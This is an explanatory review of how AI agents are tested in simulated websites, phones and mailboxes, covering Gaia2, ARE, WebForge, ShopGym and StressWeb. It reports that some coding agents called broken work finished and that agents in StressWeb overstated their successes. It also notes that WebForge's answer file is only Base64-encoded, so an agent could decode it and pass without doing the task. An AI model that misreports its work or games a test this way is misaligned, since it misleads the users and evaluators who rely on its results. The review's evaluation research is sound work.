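The published pass^20 for Kimi-K3 is 17.60%, but the model passed all 20 runs on 68 of 507 tasks, which is 13.4%. Li and colleagues say that their table uses the shortcut, (c/n)ᵏ, because the strict formula gives no credit for a task passed 19 times out of 20 and so separates weak models poorly. However, the published figure for Opus 5 matches the strict count exactly. Under the strict formula, Opus 5 scores 47.5% and Kimi-K3 scores 13.4%, a wider gap than the published one.

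Kimi-K3 completed 476 tasks at least once, more than any other model. Since it missed only 31, at least 75 of the 106 tasks Opus 5 did not complete were possible. On these figures, a user who can check the result and try again might prefer Kimi-K3 to GPT-6 Astra, but that advantage may not carry over to real use.

Every new attempt in Thinkingbox starts from clean records, whereas a second attempt in a real inbox or shop starts with the changes left by the first.

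A single average also hides differences between the top models. Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are too close on pass@1 to separate (66.5% and 65.4%, with margins of error of three or four points), but GPT-5.4 succeeded on every attempt for only 128 tasks.

### Too clean and too few

Supporters of live testing object that these copies leave out the difficult parts, and the designers largely agree. Garg and colleagues removed CAPTCHAs and bot detection from REAL, and their agents never have to log in. They warn that purely synthetic environments are often less complex than real websites, and that results on REAL are not equivalent to performing actions on the real sites. They also leave most tasks that span several apps for later, although the filter errand needs three. AppWorld, another set of imitation apps, does link its apps.

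Simulated environments vary greatly in size. The *WebArena* shop has 90,000 products, while the whole database of Thinkingbox's retailer has 86 rows. In a database that small, an agent will rarely find two customers called Maya unless somebody added them on purpose.

Li and colleagues list other omissions. Their simulated users always cooperate, never misremember anything and never change their minds. The tasks are reconstructions of confidential business cases, and the researchers don't claim that they represent office work in general. Each task has exactly one correct final state, so the researchers excluded any job with several defensible outcomes. The sites in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* are similarly restricted, with exactly one item that fits each request. In ordinary shopping, several items are usually acceptable. For example, six filters might cost less than £30, and a sensible person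 would be happy with any of four.

A separate problem with having only a few worlds is that developers can train on them. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 187 tasks outside the benchmark, using Thinkingbox's verdicts as the training signal, and the model's pass@1 on the benchmark rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. This is a strength of the sandbox, as they say, but some of the gain may come from the model learning how Thinkingbox works, and the benchmark score doesn't distinguish that from a general improvement.

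Defenders of fixed copies reply that a narrow measurement can still rank agents. Pop-ups and login pages would lower every agent's score, but the ranking would stay the same if all scores fell by about the same amount. The results within Thinkingbox give some reason to doubt that they would. Opus 5 came first of 18 models overall but eighth on hotel bookings. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 69% of runs at the retailer and 8% at the car insurer. If the ranking changes this much between five companies in one sandbox built by one team, it could well change between a copy and the original.

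REAL provides weak evidence of this too. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, the model behind Operator, scored 7% on REAL in April 2025, below the general-purpose GPT-4o at 14%. Around the same time, Operator was one of the few agents that stood out on Online-Mind2Web's live tasks. The tasks and harnesses differed, so this doesn't prove that either ranking was wrong.

A more modest claim is easier to defend: failure on a clean copy is informative even if success is not. An agent that can't order from a shop with no pop-ups, login or CAPTCHA is unlikely to manage on the real site. Copies were therefore very useful in April 2025, when the best model on REAL passed 41% of the tasks. On the ten sites in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, the leading agents from Anthropic and OpenAI now pass 85.3% and 82.7%, and this defence weakens as their scores rise.

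Designers can make a fixed environment harder without giving up control. In that benchmark, they added look-alike products that match the right one in the search results and differ only on their own pages, for example in who sells them, so the agent has to open each page and compare. The agent doesn't have to work quickly, though, because nothing in the shop sells out in the meantime.

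## The case for simulations that run on their own clock

In most simulations, the world stops while the agent is thinking. Meta's team argues in *ARE* that this pause leaves ordinary parts of an assistant's job untested, such as handling messages that arrive in the middle of other work and changes that happen before the agent acts. The pause also removes deadlines, because the agent can't be late. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) criticizes benchmarks built on video games for the same reason. If the game pauses while the model decides, slow decisions aren't penalized, and the score may not predict how the model would play in a game that kept running.

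Live sites change while an agent works, but testers can't replay those changes. Meta's team thinks a simulation with a running clock can provide changes that testers can replay. For example, a tester can write a late reply from Maya, a simulated contact, and schedule it to arrive at the same time in every run.

*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) accepts that pausing the simulation while the agent thinks works well for coding and most computer use, where nothing changes unless someone acts. The objection to pausing applies to errands that involve other people, limited stock or a deadline, which make up much of what people would ask a personal assistant to do.

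Some benchmarks simulate time but advance the clock only when the agent acts. In Vending-Bench, for example, an agent manages a vending-machine business and receives everything new, such as customers' purchases, in one batch each simulated morning. The agent can plan over many days, but nothing interrupts it during the day, and it can think for an hour without losing any simulated time.

Batches of this kind probably make the work easier. *Async-RBench* (2026) tested nine agents that hand parts of a job to helper agents. In one condition the helpers' results came back in batches, and in the other they arrived while the main agent was still working. The agents completed an average of 29.7% of tasks in the first condition and 26.0% in the second. The difference is small, and a helper's results are not quite the same as a flatmate's messages, but all nine agents completed fewer tasks in the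 second condition.

### How ARE runs an errand

An ARE environment is a set of apps, each with its own data and tools. The designers label each tool as read or write, and also by whether it is for the agent, the user, or only the simulation. The simulation uses its tools for events such as adding a message from Maya to the chat.

Everything that happens, including the agent's own actions, is an event with a time. A tester can schedule an event at a fixed time, so that the cheap filter sells out four minutes after the start, or tie it to another event, so that Maya answers 200 seconds after the agent writes to her.

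A dependency graph records which events have to happen before others. If Maya's answer depends on the agent's question, she won't answer unless the agent asks. One event can depend on several others, and separate branches of the graph can run at the same time. The tester can also add conditions, such as having a cab firm cancel a ride only if the agent has booked one. The software queues scheduled events by time, carries each one out when it is due, and logs it. To understand a failure, a developer can go back to any point in the log, edit what the agent did there, and run the scenario on from that point.

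The agent finds out about events through notifications, much as a person does with a phone. ARE has three levels.

| Level | What the agent hears about without looking |
|---|---|
| Low | Messages from its user |
| Medium | Also emails, chat messages, other people's calendar changes, and news of the user's orders and cab rides |
| High | Also changes unrelated to the agent's work, such as new products, discount codes or flats to rent |

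At any notification level, the agent can still open the inbox and check. Meta's benchmark Gaia2 uses the medium level by default, which makes some tasks harder than they look. One example task asks the agent to buy red running shoes as soon as they are available in size 6 for under $100. A new size in the shop triggers a notification only at the high level, so at the default level the agent has to keep checking the shop.

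Notifications reach the agent only at the start of its next step, so if Maya sends a message while the agent is reasoning at length, the agent does not see it until it finishes reasoning.

If a model takes 30 seconds to produce its next action, 30 seconds pass in the simulation, and any events the tester scheduled for that time occur. An agent with nothing to do can call a tool that waits for a set time or until the next notification. The simulation then jumps from one event to the next, so a scenario that covers several hours can finish in minutes.

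### The same errand at two speeds

Suppose the user says: "Ask Maya whether she'll be in on Thursday. If she hasn't answered after exactly three minutes, send the filter to the collection point." The tester has scheduled Maya's answer, which is yes, for 3 minutes 20 seconds after the question. A fast agent needs 5 seconds for each response and a slow one needs 30. Both follow the same plan, and for simplicity the tools themselves take no time. (All of these numbers are invented, except that the allowed window is Gaia2's: an action may come up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.)

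| | Fast agent | Slow agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the right Maya | 0:05 | 0:30 |
| Sends the question | 0:10 | 1:00 |
| Starts a three-minute wait | 0:15 | 1:30 |
| Order is due | 3:10 | 4:00 |
| Wait ends | 3:15 | 4:30 |
| Maya's answer arrives | 3:30 | 4:20 |
| Places the order | 3:20, to the collection point | 5:00, to the flat |

The fast agent is 10 seconds late but still within the window, so it passes. Maya says yes 10 seconds later, which is inconvenient for everyone, but the agent did what the user asked.

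When the slow agent finishes waiting, it finds an answer from Maya and sensibly has the filter sent to the flat. It fails on both counts, because the order is a minute late and goes to the wrong place.

With this plan, an agent that takes L seconds per response always orders 2L seconds late, because it spends L seconds producing the request to wait and another L producing the order. To be no more than 25 seconds late, it must produce each response in 12.5 seconds or less.

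The slow agent could still have passed by asking for a two-minute wait. It would then have resumed at 3:30 and ordered at 4:00, exactly on time. But it can only plan this way if it knows how long it takes to think. ARE has a tool for checking the time, though each check takes the slow agent another 30 seconds.

### What repeats and what does not

Both runs took place in a deterministic environment. *SCLATE* (2026), a platform for testing agents that learn over time, independently checked this by running the same agent on 50 Gaia2 scenarios in Meta's original software and in two versions of its own. Every scheduled event arrived in the same order on all three, usually within a second of its due time and always within two.

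A score on tasks like this depends on the server running the model and when the test takes place, as well as on the model itself. If the slow agent's supplier moved it to hardware three times as fast, the agent would respond in 10 seconds, order 20 seconds late, and pass.

In early experiments, Meta's team let real time run while they queried commercial models, and scores fell, largely because suppliers limited how often anyone could send requests. The team discarded those runs because they were impossible to reproduce. By default, the simulation now pauses while the model responds, then moves its clock forward by however long the model took to generate the response. If two requests fail and waste 90 seconds, and a third produces an answer in 20, the clock moves forward only 20 seconds.

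The software measures those 20 seconds on the tester's side, so they probably still include network delays and some of the effect of a busy server. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as colleagues in a simulated organisation, objects that this method makes the score depend on how a supplier serves the model. It instead counts each turn as 30 simulated seconds for every model. An agent can still miss a deadline, but only by doing things in the wrong order or misjudging when to wait.

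Advancing the clock by a fixed amount makes runs easier to repeat, but the designers accept that it makes the simulation less realistic. Nothing in their world can run alongside the agent, which rules out live meetings and conversations between colleagues that the agent is not part of. A model can also think for ten minutes while the clock advances by only half a minute, although its user would notice the full delay. Which method is better depends on the question. Someone choosing an assistant to use this month should want the score to include the real delay, while a researcher comparing how well two models plan should probably want to exclude it.

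### Gaia2 and its seven splits

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone with twelve apps and 101 tools. The phone has ten versions, each belonging to a different invented person. People wrote 800 of the scenarios, 160 for each of five abilities. The other 320 are altered copies of a smaller set of 160. Half of the copies add noise, and half replace the apps with other agents. An agent passes if its write actions match a list the annotators prepared, in an acceptable order and, where timing matters, at the right time.

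One annotator wrote each scenario and its solution. To catch mistakes, two more solved the scenario without seeing that solution, and a fourth compared all three solutions.

The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs. GPT-5 appears at its lowest and highest settings for how much reasoning it does before acting.

| Split | What the agent has to do | GPT-5 (minimal) | GPT-5 (high) | Claude Sonnet 4 Thinking |
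|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Make many changes in the right order | 31.9 | 69.2 | 62.1 |
| Search | Combine facts from several apps | 26.2 | 79.6 | 60.6 |
| Ambiguity | Notice an unclear or impossible request and say so | 20.6 | 51.9 | 27.3 |
| Adaptability | Change a plan after a reply or a cancellation | 19.2 | 40.4 | 42.1 |
| Time | Act at the right moment | 5.2 | 0.0 | 8.5 |
| Noise | Cope with failing tools and irrelevant events | 13.1 | 35.4 | 31.2 |
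| Agent2Agent | Work through other agents instead of using apps directly | 11.5 | 17.9 | 32.5 |
| Average | | 18.2 | 42.1 | 37.8 |

Every model in the table does better on Execution and Search, the splits most like older benchmarks, than on any other split. Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE* (2025), the post that launched the benchmark, concludes that success at following instructions and finding information is a poor predictor of success under more realistic conditions.

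More thinking improved GPT-5's score on every split except Time. There, its score fell from 5.2% at the minimal setting to 2.3% at the low setting and 0% at the highest, where it failed all 480 runs.

### Taking the thinking time out

To find out how much the models' slowness had lowered their scores, Meta's team reran the Time split, counting every action as one simulated second however long the model took. Scores rose from 0% to 34.4% for GPT-5 (high) and from 8.1% to 26.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 without extended thinking.

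Claude was ahead when thinking took time, but GPT-5 was ahead when it took almost none. A simplified test may therefore not rank agents correctly. Someone relying on a benchmark that pauses would have chosen GPT-5 for exactly the tasks on which it never succeeded when thinking took time.

But slowness explains only some of the failures, because GPT-5 still failed almost two-thirds of the runs with the delay removed. Its score of 34.4% is not far below its Adaptability score, which suggests these tasks would be fairly hard even for a model that answered instantly. Time scenarios contain distracting events, and the agent has to keep track of what it is waiting for.

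The harness may also be part of the problem, because it allows only one action at a time and some Time scenarios call for several at once. Froger and colleagues therefore tried a version that allows several actions in a single step.

| Time split | One action per step | Several actions per step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.1% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 5.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5 (low) | 2.3% | 1.0% |
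| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.2% | 2.0% |

GPT-5 (low) finished its runs 207 seconds sooner on average but did no better. Froger and colleagues conclude that the models, not the harness, are the main limit. They may be right, but another feature of the harness could matter more. It discards a model's reasoning after each step, which they acknowledge may not suit GPT-5 or Claude. A model that has to work out its plan again before every action does so while the simulation's clock is running.

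GPT-5 (high) was also very slow in absolute terms. When Meta's team stopped the model's runs after 30 minutes, its score fell by about 10 points on Execution and 20 on Search, so many of its successes in those categories must have taken longer than that. It therefore had little chance of completing tasks designed to fit into five minutes.

Human annotators could solve every task, although they took longer overall than any of the models, partly because they were clicking through ARE's own interface. A person may take a long time to find the right contact and still press a button exactly on time, because people can watch a clock while they wait and don't have to finish a long train of thought before acting.

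Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built three games that keep going while the model reasons. As the games got harder and faster, a system that combined quick responses with slower planning consistently beat agents that used only one of the two. Developers can act on a result like this. A personal assistant might similarly answer "got it, one moment" at once and work out the delivery address afterwards.

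### Noise on purpose

Gaia2's noise split makes the phone's apps unreliable. Tool names or required inputs change, and each call has a 10% chance of failing for no reason. Irrelevant events, such as emails or new products, occur ten times a minute.

At that rate, an agent that makes 20 tool calls has only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of having none fail. The irrelevant events add up to about 50 in a five-minute scenario.

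Noise like this could make test results random, so Meta's team checked how it affects scores by running Claude Sonnet 4 on the smaller set of 160 scenarios at four noise levels.

| Noise | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| Low | 35.0% |
| Medium (the default) | 23.8% |
| High | 8.1% |

The rise from none to low is only six scenarios and is probably chance, but the drop from medium to high is much too large to be chance. More noise makes the tasks harder, at least for this one model, and a tester can choose how much to add. The check doesn't show that a 10% failure rate is realistic. Few people would keep using a mail app that lost one request in ten, though an agent that relies on a dozen small services might occasionally see a similar failure rate.

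### Scores since 2025

GPT-5's score of 42.1% dates from September 2025. It still ranked first on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* in June 2026, but only because nobody had added an entry since 30 September 2025. Meta had submitted every entry itself.

More recent scores come from research papers that use Gaia2. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on 128 scenarios from the Execution, Search, Adaptability and Time splits. Their average leaves out the other three splits, so the fair comparison is with GPT-5 (high)'s average on the same four, 47.3%.

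| Model | Average of four splits | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 47.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.9% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with helper agents | 53.9% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with helper agents | 55.5% | 28.1% |

The helper agents in this system can stop partway through a job and ask the main agent for new instructions or different tools. Each split has only 32 scenarios, so Gemini 3 Flash's improvement on Time is only four more tasks, which could be chance. The difference from GPT-5's score of zero is harder to attribute to chance. If Feng and colleagues counted thinking time in the default way, that difference fits the idea that quick models do better on this split, since both of the models they used are light and built for speed. Neither is a flagship model, so the best agents available now could well score higher.

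When reading new Gaia2 scores, it also helps to know what the model trained on, because the 800 original scenarios are public. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) uses some of them for training. It puts each simulated phone in either the training set or the test set, so the model never trains on the personal data used in the test, but both sets have the same apps and tools.

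### Five minutes, and a script

Gaia2 caps Time scenarios at five minutes to make them easier to write and run, but the cap also makes speed matter far more than it does in most errands. In the version of the filter errand that opened this reference, Maya took forty minutes to answer, and the parcel was not due until Thursday. An agent that thinks for two minutes before each action could handle that errand comfortably and still score zero on Gaia2's Time split. GPT-5's score of zero there is good evidence about jobs with a 25-second margin. Such jobs are not typical, though they do exist. In one example, the user is standing in a queue, waiting to hear how many glasses to buy.

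ARE can run scenarios that last for days, because simulated waiting takes almost no real time, but Gaia2 doesn't use this ability. *ReLiveGym* (2026) has much longer tasks, which last from days to weeks. It also replays changes that its builders recorded in the real world, whereas Gaia2's annotators had to invent theirs.

Gaia2 also pauses its clock when the agent ends a turn by reporting to its user, and restarts it at the user's next message. If the agent asks which of two filters to buy, neither can sell out before the user answers. On the Adaptability split, changes of plan arrive only after the agent has reported that the first part of the job is done. In one task, a friend asks to see a different flat after the agent has finished making the original arrangements. This makes the scenarios easier to score, but they don't test how an agent handles a change that arrives while it is still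 working.

The instructions are also more explicit than real ones. Annotators had to include precise times, such as "after exactly 3 minutes", and on the Ambiguity split they had to tell the agent to report anything unclear. Most people would say "give her a few minutes" and expect the agent to report anything unclear without being told.

The annotators wrote every message before any agent ran, so Maya can be late, but she can't respond to what the agent said. If an agent asks her a reasonable question that nobody foresaw, it will get the prepared answer or none at all. On the Ambiguity split, the user never clarifies anything, and the scenario ends once the agent has pointed out the problem.

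Mistakes have few consequences for a related reason. When an agent goes wrong in a scenario with several turns, the software normally stops the run after that turn, because the remaining events would no longer make sense. The test therefore can't show whether the agent would have noticed its mistake and apologised.

*SCLATE* points out a further restriction in Gaia2, that only the scenario can schedule events. A real assistant could set itself a reminder for Thursday morning and get on with something else, but the agent in Gaia2 can only wait.

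Some of these limits come from the work of writing tasks. Someone has to think of each late reply, decide what it depends on, and list the actions that would count as correct. Meta's team built a graphical editor that made this about five times faster, but their annotators soon struggled to write Search tasks that the best models of 2025 could not solve.

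## The case for generating many artificial worlds

Fixed copies are too clean and too few mainly because people build them by hand. Yuan and colleagues cite TheAgentCompany, a simulated company whose builders spent about 3,000 hours on 175 tasks, or roughly 17 hours per task. When each task takes that long, builders will leave out details such as cookie banners. If AI can build a simulated shop in an afternoon, they can make one version with a banner and another without.

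When simulated shops are cheap to build, testers can also make many different ones, keep each one fixed, and move the agent between them to control what varies. They can keep some shops private so that developers can't train on them.

### Building a shop from a written description

ShopGym, which researchers at Shopify and North Carolina State University released in May 2026, turns a live shop into an artificial one in six steps.

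1. A program downloads the live shop's public pages, including its catalogue and its delivery and returns policies.
2. A planning agent reads them and lists the features to explore, such as the basket and the search box.
3. For each feature, a new agent opens the live shop, tries the feature out and describes how it works, leaving out the names of brands, products and people.
4. A model merges these notes into one specification.
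5. Other models use the specification to invent products, descriptions and pictures.
6. Coding agents write the site one feature at a time. After each round, programs test things like links and the basket, another agent looks for visible faults in a browser, and the next coding agent receives a list of repairs.

The specification for one cookware shop records 164 products costing between $0.98 and $5,499, a basket that slides in from the right, and a cookie banner with three buttons. The coding agents see this document but never the original shop. This keeps the copy anonymous and lets a tester change it by editing the text or merging the specifications of several shops.

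Savadikar and colleagues start a fresh coding agent for each round because long-running agents left parts of the site broken and reported that they had finished. When they generated seven more shops, the checks found 88 visual or quality faults and 26 functional ones, which the agents then repaired.

Generating a shop with GPT-5.5 cost $58 to $61 and took 2.6 to 3.8 hours, based on six runs on two shops. In a single run with GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, the building stage cost $8.47, compared with $46 to $48 for GPT-5.5, but took longer. People still inspect the results, but inspection time fell from an hour per shop for the first three to about ten minutes for the latest seven because the team added automatic checks for recurring faults.

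The ten shops the team compared differ in structure as well as colour. Their home pages have between 238 and 1,462 elements, and their product listings have between zero and 93 filter checkboxes.

### What the generated shops leave out

To compare generated shops with real ones, Savadikar and colleagues mapped each shop as a set of page states and the transitions between them. For example, a page with its menu closed is one state, the same page with its menu open is another, and clicking the menu is a transition. Seven real shops and three generated ones had similar numbers of states, averaging 22 and 24. But the generated shops averaged only 188 transitions, 40% fewer than the real shops' 314.

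Most of the missing transitions are links to other sites, marketing pages and extra features, which the designers left out on purpose. An agent in a generated shop therefore has fewer links that could take it away from its task. Other counts were closer. The real shops averaged 1,724 clickable elements and the generated ones 1,494. These averages come from very few shops, and the generated shops were not copies of the seven real ones. The counts also don't measure whether the content is confusing, since two filters with nearly identical names add as many links as two with clearly different names.

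The generated shops have no login, changing stock, network delays or experiments that show different visitors different pages. Shopping tasks end when the right items are in the basket, and agents are instructed not to click checkout, so the water-filter errand would stop before the order. Savadikar and colleagues accept that a good score shows ability under stable conditions and doesn't guarantee success on live shops. However, agents had similar average success on three real shops and close copies of them.

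### Putting the mess back

Yuan and colleagues, at Tencent and Tsinghua University, describe a three-way conflict between realism, reproducibility and scale. Live and controlled benchmarks both take too much human work to produce in large numbers. Their system, WebForge, released in April 2026, generates a small website for each task without human annotators. They illustrate its four stages with a task about booking a wedding venue.

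In the planning stage, one model drafts the task and a second revises it. In one task, the user wants a date in May 2026 when the venue is in one of its two cheaper price bands and the white roses are in full bloom. The second model adds a 10% service fee and a preference for a Saturday, which makes 16 May the best date and $11,440 the correct total.

In the generation step, an agent looked at three real wedding websites for ideas about layout and tone, then built eight pages. The price calendar and the flowering chart are images, so the agent under test has to read them visually.

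In the **Refine** stage, another agent added ten pages so that links such as "Blog" lead somewhere. It also added a cookie banner, which appears after one second, and a pop-up advertising a private tour, which covers the page after a random delay of 5 to 15 seconds. On other sites, this stage can add network delays.

**Validate.** An agent that already has the solution follows it in a real browser, to check that the task can be done.

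A wrong booking on the finished site produces a believable but wrong confirmation code. A bad date, the wrong catering and the wrong number of guests each produce a different code, so a tester can see which mistake the agent made.

Two details weaken the tester's control. Because the pop-up's delay is random, two runs can differ even if the agent acts identically in both. Choosing the delay once for each task would fix this. The site also keeps the correct code in a data file, labeled "ground_truth". Yuan and colleagues describe the code as encrypted, but it is in Base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse. An agent that opened the file could decode the answer and pass without booking anything, because WebForge scores only the final answer.

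Yuan and colleagues did not measure WebForge's realism by running matching tasks on live sites. As indirect evidence, they cite the Browser Use Benchmark, a separate set of 100 hard tasks, which ranks Gemini 3 Pro above Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both above GPT-5. WebForge ranks the first two in the same order, but it tested GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5, so the agreement covers only two models, which would fall in the same order half the time by chance.

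### What deliberate changes do to scores

To measure how much disturbances affect an agent, a tester has to run the same tasks with and without them. In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with eight models on ten generated sites, including a shop, a mailbox and a calendar. People checked the sites and corrected small faults. Each model attempted 149 tasks on the clean sites and again under six kinds of disturbance. The scores below are the average share of checkpoints passed, so an agent gets partial credit for unfinished tasks.

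| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clean site | 54.3% |
| Clutter and decoys in the page's code | 49.8% |
| Actions that fail at random | 46.1% |
| Resized, rotated or shifted page elements | 45.8% |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% |
| Double click required, with instructions on the page | 31.3% |
| Double click required, without instructions | 26.2% |

Computer science students passed every checkpoint in every condition. They needed an average of 7 steps on the clean sites, 9.7 with pop-ups and 7.7 when the site required an unexplained double click. When a single click only selected an item, the students evidently tried something else. Many agents kept clicking, and one repeated the same action 92 times in a row. Agents also overestimated their success, and in the worst condition they claimed 5.3 times as many successes as they had.

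The argument that a clean copy can at least rank agents correctly may hold for some kinds of mess but not others. Pop-ups left the top three models in the same order, though GPT-5.2 dropped from fourth to sixth. The double-click rule with instructions moved Claude Opus 4.5 from fifth to second.

The size of each drop depends on how severe the designers made the disturbance. They set actions to fail 35% of the time, compared with 10% in Gaia2's noise split, and few shops require a double click. The 11-point drop from pop-ups is probably the most relevant to an ordinary errand. Bai and colleagues tested the disturbances one at a time, while a real page may have a banner, a delay and a broken button at once. Even on clean sites, the models averaged between 49 and 80 steps where people needed seven, which may be partly due to the harness.

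Designers can also vary a whole site to study drift without waiting for real sites to change. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions. Five follow the history of web design from its early days to the present, and the sixth is a plain modern version. The oldest encyclopedia has its search box at the bottom of the page, and the fifth version of the news site hides its search box behind an icon. The content and the 231 goals are the same in all six versions, which gives 1,386 tasks.

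Success rates varied most across versions for agents that worked from pictures of the page. Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small model, completed 2.6% to 21.4% of tasks, depending on the version, when it saw screenshots with numbered labels on the buttons, and 20.4% to 27.8% when it read the page's code.

Ishmam and Marino also trained another small model, Qwen-3 4B, on different sets of versions.

| Training | Success on version 5 | Success on version 6 |
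|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 only | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on one old design made the model worse on newer ones, while training on five designs helped even on the unseen sixth. This supports using many worlds, at least for training. But the model trained on five designs also saw about five times as many examples, which could explain some of its advantage.

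Larger models may cope better with redesigned sites. Ishmam and Marino produced the training examples by giving GPT-5 plans that people had checked. GPT-5 succeeded on 757 of 768 tasks across all six versions of the site. The plans surely helped, but people had refined each one on only one version.

Building varied sites also takes more work. Ishmam and Marino estimate that each of theirs took about six times as much as a conventional one. They used coding agents and archived pages to recreate the old designs, then measured 246 pages to check that features such as layouts that adapt to phones appear in a historically plausible order. They don't claim that their versions exactly match real pages from particular years.

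### Who chooses the mess

Supporters of live testing would object that designers can add only the problems they think of, and they would rarely think of a form that rejects Canadian postcodes. Savadikar and colleagues similarly argue that WebForge and other generators may miss the layouts and unusual cases found in real online shops, because their sites are based on manuals or invented by a model.

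They respond by starting from a live shop and recording what is there. Yuan and colleagues similarly reply that their agents use real sites as design references and collect real pictures and product information. Both methods bring in some detail that nobody had to invent, but an exploring agent can record only what it encounters. In the cookware shop, the agent found that the site had a newsletter pop-up but never saw it open.

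Generated sites can also contain unplanned problems, such as date fields that are as awkward as some real ones. When the validating agent entered the wedding date, the site recorded it as "0516-02-02" and set the venue's price to zero. The agent noticed at step 12 and tried several date formats, but the price didn't update until step 20, after the agent had clicked on another field.

But if the agent had given up, WebForge would have removed the task, even though a person could probably have entered the date in seconds. The validation stage kept 934 of 1,260 tasks, including 88.9% of those about finding information but only 63.9% of those about buying and booking, which are most like the filter errand. Many of the rejected tasks were presumably broken, with missing buttons or wrong answers. But validation that relies on a model can't reliably distinguish a broken page from a working page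 that the model can't operate.

Some hard tasks remain after solvability filtering. The validating agent has the solution, so it can approve a task it could not have solved alone, and 107 of the 934 remaining tasks were not solved by any model that Yuan and colleagues tested. The filter is therefore more likely to remove tasks with awkward pages than tasks that require difficult reasoning. Having people review a sample of the rejected tasks would show how often awkward pages were the reason.

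Another worry is that models will build sites that suit models. On the wedding site, the refining agent replaced the browser's alert boxes with messages on the page, because many agents can't close those boxes. This made the task possible for them but removed an obstacle that a real site might have. Models from the same companies can also both build the test and take it. Gemini 3 Pro drafted the wedding task and Claude Opus 4.5 revised it, and the two best scores on WebForge belong to Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two top scorers may simply be the best models in the group, as their ranking on the Browser Use Benchmark suggests.

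ShopGym reduces this overlap because Claude built its first shops, while the agents under test used models from OpenAI and Google. Savadikar and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 build shops from the same specification. The shops were similar in structure but looked noticeably different. Running agents from several companies on shops like these would show whether a model does better in a shop it built.

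These generators can't yet produce some kinds of mess. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their sites, which run entirely in the browser with no server, can't reproduce prices that change by the second or several people using a site at once. The sites can show a pop-up that covers the basket, but they can't simulate another customer buying the last filter.

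## Whether invented mailboxes and linked accounts resemble real ones

Designers of simulated shops can look at real ones first. Savadikar and colleagues invented the products in their shops, but they had live catalogues to work from. Mailboxes are private, so designers have to make up the emails, contacts and past orders that an agent will search through, and they have little to compare the result with.

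Invented data can contradict itself, for example when the inbox holds a receipt for an order that is missing from the shop's records. Consistent data can still be unrealistic if every message is short, polite and useful. Designers have worked hard on consistency, but realism is harder to check. Too much consistency can also make the data less realistic, since real records often contradict each other.

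### How Gaia2 fills a phone

Gaia2's scenarios take place on ten invented phones, which Meta's team calls universes. One belongs to a retired French physics professor and another to a Chinese professional athlete. Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B generated most of the phones' content.

*ARE* describes how Meta's team kept the apps consistent. The model expanded short character sketches from PersonaHub, a public collection, into contacts who fit a particular place. One of these contacts became the phone's owner. The model then wrote chats, emails and a calendar around these people. Before the model wrote each email, the software looked up the existing contacts, so everyone in the inbox is also in the address book. The model wrote the calendar one week at a time, summarizing each week and using the summary to write the next.

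Because the apps share contacts, a scenario can move between them. In one scenario, the user wants the family's streaming password, and the agent asks the user's mother for it by chat. She replies by email, and the agent has to notice this and forward the password to the father. The scenario works only if both apps identify the same person as the mother.

A universe holds about 400,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, or roughly 300,000 words. This rises to about 800,000 tokens once the software has sorted the text into each app's format.

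Meta's team acknowledges that the process doesn't handle more complex links between apps. Nothing ensures that a message's timing fits the calendar, that two people have the same relationship in chat as in email, or that a photo someone mentions exists. For example, the owner might send a long chat message in the middle of a meeting. A human reader would probably overlook such inconsistencies, but an agent that has to forward a photo may search for a file that doesn't exist.

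Shopping is handled separately. Each universe has 500 products from a public Amazon dataset, and no step in the process matches old orders to receipts in the inbox. The stored files are the same on all ten phones, so the physics professor and the athlete have identical documents.

### From a hundred people to one

AppWorld, released in 2024, instead puts many people in one world. *ProST* (2025), which uses AppWorld to train small models, lists its nine apps, which are simplified versions of Amazon, Spotify, Venmo, Gmail, Todoist, SimpleNote and Splitwise, plus a phone and a file system. Agents operate them by writing code. About 100 fictional people have accounts, and *Position* (2026), which also uses AppWorld, says some of them are family members or roommates.

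These relationships allow requests that a single account couldn't support. To split the electricity bill with a user's roommates, for example, the agent has to find out who they are and then charge the right accounts. But most tasks use only one or two apps (1.8 on average), and the people in AppWorld have little recorded history. Its 370,000 database rows average about 3,700 per person, and some of those must be songs and products that don't belong to any one person.

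In *MYPCBENCH*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) call AppWorld the closest earlier design to their own but object that accounts like AppWorld's hold little personal history. Their simulated computer belongs to Michael Scott, the manager in the American sitcom *The Office*, and contains 2,398 emails, 1,812 bank transactions, 679 calendar events, 2,526 messages and 402 food-delivery orders, spread over 17 linked web apps and a desktop.

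A program generates these records from a single description of Michael's life, so one event leaves traces in several places. His trip to Philadelphia appears as a flat booking, two bank charges, a calendar entry, two boarding passes, three emails and some chat messages. His browser history also shows that he looked up a hotel. These records are considerably richer than those in Gaia2, where a model wrote the emails and the calendar separately and only the contacts had to match.

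Agents have difficulty following these links. Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 55.4% of the 184 tasks, but only 36% of those involving seven or more apps. For GPT-5.5, the rate fell from 29.3% to 4.5%. Tasks with more apps also tend to have more steps, so the links may not fully explain the drop. Still, a benchmark whose tasks rarely involve more than one app would not capture most of this difficulty.

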